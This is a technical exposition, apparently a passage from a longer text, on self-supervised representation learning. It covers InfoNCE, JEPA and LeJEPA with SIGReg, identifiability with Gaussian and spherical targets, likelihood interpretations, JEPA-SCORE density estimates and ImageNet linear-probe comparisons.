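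Marks thinks of SAEs as a kind of "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's internal mechanisms. On this view, they are closer to methods for exploring data than to encoders that recover a true h. A reply to Marks noted that it is still unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to the model's activations nor compute-heavy training beforehand.

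## Can a useful encoder be learned without modelling the data?

Sparse autoencoders, like almost every method so far, learn their encoder alongside a model of x. Another family of methods has no decoder. The developer makes two related versions of each data point, called views, and trains the encoder so that the codes of the two views agree. The views can be two altered copies of a photograph, two moments in a video or two halves of a document. For the film service, they can be the first and second films a viewer watched.

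### Picking out the right partner

InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss, turns agreement into a multiple-choice question. Given the code of one view, a classifier has to pick out its partner from a batch. Suppose the encoder gives film a the code 1, film b the code −1 and film c the code 0, and a batch contains three viewers with records (a, a), (b, b) and (c, a). The loss takes four steps:

1. Encode the first films as z and the second films as z′. Here z is 1, −1 and 0, and z′ is 1, −1 and 1.
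2. Score every combination of a first and a second film by f(z, z′) = exp(θzz′), where θ is a learned number, here 1.
3. Divide each score by the total for its first film. The result is the probability that the classifier gives to each candidate partner.
4. Take the logarithm of the probability of the true partner, and average over the batch.

| Viewer | Score with viewer 1's second film | With viewer 2's | With viewer 3's | Probability of the true partner | Its logarithm |
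|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (a, a) | 2.72 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 0.47 | −0.76 |
| 2: (b, b) | 0.37 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.79 | −0.24 |
| 3: (c, a) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

The average log-probability is −0.70 nats, compared with −log 3 ≈ −1.10 for guessing. Training adjusts the encoder and θ to raise this average. For viewer 1, the classifier can't give the correct candidate a probability much above one half, because film a is the second film for two of the candidates.

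The useless high-rate code from earlier, which recorded whether the first film was c, doesn't lower the InfoNCE loss, because watching c first doesn't change the chance of watching c second. Only the viewer's type links the two viewings, so the encoder can lower the loss only by capturing information about the type.

### Why mutual information is not the explanation

Adding the logarithm of the number of candidates to the average gives 0.40 nats for this batch. Averaged over many batches, the result can't exceed the mutual information between the codes of the two views. The mutual information between two viewings is only 0.067 nats, so this batch's value is high by chance. The models with and without viewer types differed by the same 0.067 nats, because the model without types treats the two viewings as independent. Researchers at first thought InfoNCE succeeded because it approximately maximises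 mutual information.

Tschannen and colleagues, in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, reject this explanation because an invertible scrambling of the codes leaves their mutual information unchanged. They also argue that better estimates of mutual information lead to worse representations. They attribute the usefulness of the representations to the simple form of the score f, which limits how it can compare codes.

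Suppose the encoder instead gives film a the code 0, film b −1 and film c 1. This relabelling is invertible, so the mutual information is still 0.067 nats. But with the best θ and an unlimited number of candidates, InfoNCE gives 0.065 nats for the original code and only 0.005 for the scrambled one. The simple score therefore pushes the encoder to put the two kinds of film at opposite ends of the scale.

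### A guarantee from independence

In *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020) prove that a related method gives useful features. The learner predicts one part of the data, x₂, from another, x₁, by minimising squared error. The best prediction is the average of x₂ given x₁, ψ(x₁) = E[x₂|x₁], which the learner uses as the representation of x₁.

The proof assumes that the label y takes k values and that x₁ and x₂ are independent once y is fixed. It also assumes that the k average vectors E[x₂|y] are linearly independent. Then

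ψ(x₁) = Σ_y p(y|x₁) E[x₂|x₁, y] = Σ_y p(y|x₁) E[x₂|y].

The first step averages over the label, and the second uses the independence of x₁ and x₂ given the label. The vectors E[x₂|y] are the same for every data point and linearly independent, so we can solve for the weights p(y|x₁). Each label's probability is therefore a linear function of ψ(x₁), even if it is a complicated function of x₁.

For the film service, let y be the viewer's type, x₁ the first ten films and x₂ the next film, coded as a vector with one entry per film. The first entry of ψ is the probability that the next film is a, which equals 0.1 + 0.5 p(A|x₁). A viewer who has watched a four times and b and c three times each is type A with odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. The prediction ψ is then (0.529, 0.171, 0.3), and (0.529 − 0.1) / 0.5 recovers the probability of type A. This probability is an S-shaped function of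 the film counts but is linear in the prediction.

If the service predicted only whether the next film is c, it would learn nothing, since both types choose c with probability 0.3. The second assumption rules out this case.

Once the learner knows ψ, a linear predictor trained on n labelled points has an excess risk of about kσ²/n, up to logarithmic factors, where σ² measures the noise in the label. This risk doesn't depend on the dimension of x₁ or the complexity of the function from x₁ to y. The guarantee assumes a hidden-variable model in which y is the hidden variable h, but the learner doesn't have to fit that model or specify p(x₁|y).

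Lee and colleagues say that the independence assumption is "rarely satisfied in practice". Two halves of a photograph of a dog share the lighting, background and breed as well as the label. One remedy is to add a hidden variable with m values that accounts for the rest of the dependence. With k classes, the number of labels needed then grows with km. Ten classes and 100 kinds of background therefore count as 1,000 classes, and x₂ needs at least 1,000 entries.

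Any remaining dependence adds ε²/β² to the error. Here ε² is the average squared difference between ψ(x₁) and its prediction from the probabilities of the label and the added variable alone, and β measures how strongly x₂ depends on the label and that variable. More labels do not reduce this term.

Topic models satisfy the assumption much better, because the two halves of a document are independent given its topic proportions. Lee and colleagues show that about k labelled examples are enough for k topics if the label is a linear function of the expected proportions. Ge and colleagues' bound also covers contrastive learning, but it requires its own informative condition.

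### Predicting a code instead of the data

Predicting x₂ itself forces the learner to spend effort on every detail of x₂ that can be predicted. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts the code of x₂ instead. With encoder f and predictor g, it minimises the average of

‖g(f(x₁)) − f(x₂)‖².

A JEPA's loss is exactly zero if its encoder f and predictor g both return zero for every input. A JEPA that collapses this way has learned nothing, whereas a model with posterior collapse ignores the hidden variable h but still has to fit x. Contrastive learning avoids the JEPA's collapse because its classifier can't do better than chance when every input has the same code.

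Most JEPAs prevent collapse with training tricks. They treat the target code f(x₂) as fixed when computing gradients, and often compute it with a second encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Var-JEPA*, point out that these tricks help in practice, but the constant solution is still a minimum of the objective.

Another approach is to constrain the codes. Lee and colleagues analyse a method related to JEPA that trains the codes of x₁ and x₂ to agree while keeping the entries of each code uncorrelated, with variance 1. They prove an error bound of order α/(1 − λ) + σ²k/n, where α is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only one view, and λ is the k-th largest correlation between features of the two views. The views therefore don't need to be independent given the label. But if they share k or more strong features,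 such as the background and the lighting, λ is close to 1 and the bound is weak.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, go further and push the whole distribution of codes towards an isotropic Gaussian, which is a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Their loss combines two terms:

(1 − λ) × (prediction loss) + λ × (distance from the Gaussian).

The recommended value of the weight λ is 0.05. To compute the prediction loss, the method cuts several large and small crops from each photograph and averages the squared distance between each crop's code and the mean code of the large crops. It has no separate predictor.

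Comparing two distributions directly is hard in a thousand dimensions, so the method compares their one-dimensional projections. At each training step it draws about 1,000 random directions, projects the batch's codes onto each and checks whether the projected values look like draws from a standard normal distribution. Cramér and Wold proved that two distributions are the same if all their one-dimensional projections are the same. Balestriero and LeCun call this term SIGReg.

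For each direction, SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley test, which takes 17 values of t and compares the average of exp(itv) over the projected values v with exp(−t²/2), its value for a standard normal distribution. With a batch of 256, an encoder that always returns zero scores about 105 on this test, while codes drawn from a Gaussian score about 1.1.

Older methods match only the mean and covariance of the codes, which a non-normal distribution can share with a normal one. For example, points on two diagonal lines that form an X can have uncorrelated coordinates that are each exactly normal. SIGReg detects the X when it projects the points onto one arm, because the half on the other arm all land on zero.

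The method trained stably without a second encoder or blocked gradients. Its training loss, which requires no labels, also tracked how useful the representation was. Across runs with different settings, the rank correlation between the loss and linear-probe accuracy was about 85%. It rose to nearly 99% after dividing the loss by λ^0.4, although Balestriero and LeCun chose that exponent using the accuracies. Locatello and colleagues found no such relationship between the ELBO and disentanglement in their VAEs, though disentanglement is a different target from probe accuracy.

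### Is the Gaussian the best target?

Balestriero and LeCun claim that the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution of codes when the later task is unknown. Their argument for linear probes supports only the "isotropic" part, meaning equal spread in every direction. If the probe is trained with a penalty on large weights, then for any codes with unequal spread there is some task on which the probe is more biased than it would be with equal spread. This is a worst-case result, and unequal spread helps if the label depends on a direction with high variance.

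They prove that, without the penalty, unequal spread makes the fitted weights vary more between training sets. This is little guide to accuracy, because the predictions don't vary more if there are more labels than entries in each code. In that case, ordinary least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change to the codes.

The argument for a Gaussian distribution comes from two other kinds of classifier, one that averages the labels of all training points within some radius and one that weights them smoothly by distance. For small radii, the leading term in the bias of these classifiers, or in a bound on it, depends on a quantity determined by the distribution of the codes. Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises this quantity.

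Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give a different argument for the Gaussian, based on identifiability. Suppose the true hidden variables h are independent standard normal variables, and the second view has hidden variables

h′ = ρh + √(1 − ρ²) × fresh noise.

An unknown function turns the hidden variables h and h′ into the observed data. If the codes are exactly Gaussian and the prediction loss is as low as possible, the code is provably a rotation or reflection of h.

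The proof splits each entry of the code into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Across the two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ², and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear entry contributes 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the loss and a purely quadratic one contributes 2(1 − 0.81) = 0.38. Any nonlinear distortion therefore raises the loss.

In the earlier example of a twisted Gaussian cloud, a VAE couldn't detect the twist because it left p(x) unchanged. The twisted codes also pass the Gaussian test here, but their prediction loss is higher. The second view provides the extra information that identifies h, as the time period or class label did for Khemakhem and colleagues. A linear classifier can undo the remaining rotation, but recovering each hidden variable separately requires something more, and *DSReg* (2026) proposes a method for doing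 so.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If independent noise is added to each hidden variable and the distribution stays the same from one view to the next, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every best code is linear in h.

Many hidden variables don't fit that description. The direction from which a camera sees an object is a point on a sphere, and a robot arm's two joint angles are a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to curved spaces like these. It proves that when hidden variables are spread evenly over a sphere, a target of the same shape recovers them exactly, up to a rotation or reflection.

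They then trained encoders on rendered images from three such worlds with three target distributions. The table gives the share of the variance in the true hidden state that a linear function of the code explained on test images.

| Hidden state | Gaussian target | Spherical target | Toroidal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a robot (Gaussian) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction (sphere) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
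| Two joint angles (torus) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target gave the best result every time, although the 0.996 is the average of the five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged 0.597.

The scores in the Gaussian column are low because the Gaussian codes had only two entries. A viewing direction has three coordinates, and a linear function of two numbers can explain at most two-thirds of the variance of three uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. The score of 0.669 is at that limit. The torus has four coordinates, so its limit is one half, and its score of 0.493 is just below that. The encoders had learned about as much as a linear probe could recover from codes of that size.

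The high-dimensional experiment is a fairer comparison. Its hidden state had 128 dimensions and lay on a product of two spheres, which takes 130 coordinates to describe. A Gaussian target with 130 entries reached 0.795, against 0.967 for the matching target, so the shape of the target mattered even when the code was large enough.

These results contradict the idea that the Gaussian is best for recovering h in general, but not Balestriero and LeCun's theorem, which is about the errors of probes on unknown tasks. Nicollier and colleagues conclude that no target is best for every world. The choice of target may matter less for ordinary image encoders. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) uses the sphere as its target, but a standard Gaussian vector with 1,024 entries nearly always has a length within a few per cent of 32, so the two targets are almost the same at that size.

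### Which likelihood, and of what?

Several papers reinterpret these methods as fitting a probability model. These models cover different variables, and only some of the models include the data.

| Method | What it maximises | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with unlimited candidates | Log-likelihood of the two observed views, up to a constant | Implied by the encoder, but nobody can compute it |
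| Plain JEPA | Log-likelihood of one view's code given the other's | None |
| JEPA with a stochastic hidden variable | ELBO for one view's code given the other's | None |
| Variational JEPA with reconstruction | ELBO for the two observed views | Yes |
| LeJEPA | No likelihood | None |

Aitchison and Ganev (2021), in *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder*, give each view its own hidden variable, z for x and z′ for x′, with a joint prior p(z, z′). They don't train a decoder. They use the best possible decoder for the encoder q, which is p(x|z) = q(z|x) p*(x) / q(z), as in the earlier bounds on mutual information. Nobody knows p*, but it drops out of training. If the encoder has no randomness, the average log-likelihood of a pair is

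E[log p*(x)] + E[log p*(x′)] + E[log (p(z, z′) / (q(z) q(z′)))].

The first two terms are constants. If the prior is free to match the codes, the third term becomes their mutual information. If the prior is instead proportional to q(z) q(z′) f(z, z′), rescaled so that z keeps the distribution q(z), the third term becomes the InfoNCE objective with unlimited candidates.

For the film service, the constants add up to −2.192 nats, the score of the model without viewer types. The third term can add at most 0.067, giving the true model's score of −2.125. The codes 1, −1 and 0 with the simple score reach −2.127. Here contrastive learning gains almost as much likelihood as fitting the types, without a decoder.

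The second view is essential. Aitchison and Ganev show that with one view and one hidden variable, the same construction only requires the codes to match the prior distribution. An encoder could do this by extracting noise. SIGReg without the prediction loss has the same weakness.

Plain JEPA maximises the likelihood of its encoder's outputs rather than of the data. *VJEPA* (2026) shows that minimising JEPA's squared error is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the target code given the context code, under a Gaussian with fixed variance. Because the encoder produces both codes, it can raise this likelihood by making them easier to predict. The likelihood is highest when the encoder collapses to a constant code.

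Richer models of the codes don't necessarily prevent collapse. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) models the joint density of both codes. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) adds a hidden variable for whatever the context leaves uncertain and trains on an ELBO. The KL term in that ELBO limits how much information the hidden variable can carry about the target code but doesn't constrain the encoder, so the method keeps the moving-average encoder to prevent collapse.

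Gögl and Yau add a model of the data to JEPA. Their model draws a code for the context view from a standard Gaussian, uses it to predict a distribution for the target view's code, and decodes each code into its view. The JEPA predictor serves as the prior for the target's code, and the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability of the two observed views. A constant code reconstructs the views badly, so it is no longer automatically optimal.

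One paper calls the gap between JEPA and generative modelling "largely rhetorical rather than structural". The encoders and predictor have the same structure in both, but the likelihood of the data comes from the decoders, which a plain JEPA doesn't have. Adding decoders makes JEPA a kind of VAE, and a sufficiently powerful decoder could presumably ignore the codes, as in other VAEs. In tests on tabular data, the version with decoders did better than a plain JEPA on later tasks and was competitive with strong methods that used the raw columns.

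### Density as a by-product

An encoder can contain an estimate of p(x) without being trained to model the data. Suppose an increasing function f maps a single number x to a code with density q. Then p(x) = q(f(x)) f′(x). If the codes are spread evenly, q is constant, so log p(x) equals log f′(x) plus a constant. To spread the codes evenly, f must be steep where data are common and flat where they are rare.

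*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to JEPAs. In many dimensions, Gaussian points are spread almost evenly over a sphere, so the argument holds approximately for Gaussian codes. The Jacobian, the matrix of the encoder's derivatives, replaces the slope. The paper's estimate of log p(x), called JEPA-SCORE, is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values. The training loss contains no likelihood.

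The theorem holds only when the loss is at its minimum. An image encoder gives many different images the same code, and the Gaussian constraint doesn't determine how probability is divided among those images. Balestriero and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the encoder ignores the random alterations used to make the views and no other differences between images.

On synthetic mixtures of Gaussians, the correlation between JEPA-SCORE and the true log p(x) ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. The evidence on real images is qualitative. For one kind of bird, several encoders gave high scores to photographs of birds in flight and low scores to those of sitting birds. *LeCellModel* (2026), which applies the score to gene activity in single cells, treats it only as a relative measure because such data don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

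The score can still help find unusual examples. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, computed it with DINOv2 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Of the 25 images with the lowest scores, 60% were birds and 24% planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. Park and Um then used the score to steer a diffusion model towards rare images.

An encoder can give the data's density without producing a useful code. Darmois's rank construction also produces evenly spread codes, so its derivatives give p(x) exactly, but it can mix the hidden variables together.

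### Linear probes on ImageNet

All the models in the table were trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and the last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the 1,000 classes.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | Predict the next pixel | 1.4 billion | 60.3% |
| AIM, smallest model | Predict the next patch | 0.6 billion | 70.0% |
| LeJEPA, ViT-L | Match codes | 0.3 billion | 77.1% |
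| LeJEPA, ConvNeXtV2-H | Match codes | 0.66 billion | 78.5% |
| LeJEPA, ViT-H | Match codes | 0.6 billion | 79% |

AIM and the LeJEPA ViT-H are the closest comparison because both have about 0.6 billion parameters, and LeJEPA, the encoder-only method, leads by 9 points. iGPT is at a disadvantage because it saw images only 32 pixels wide. AIM reaches 78.2% with the attentive probe, which closes most of the gap, so its features contain much of the same information in a form that a linear classifier can't use as easily.

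Balestriero and LeCun also tested frozen encoders on eight other image collections with few labels. With one labelled example per class, the 0.3-billion-parameter LeJEPA model averaged 29.6% accuracy, while I-JEPA, an earlier JEPA with twice as many parameters and three times as many training epochs, averaged 30.2%. With ten examples per class, LeJEPA averaged 61.0% and I-JEPA 60.5%. The test didn't include a generative model, so it doesn't show which kind of training needs fewer labels.
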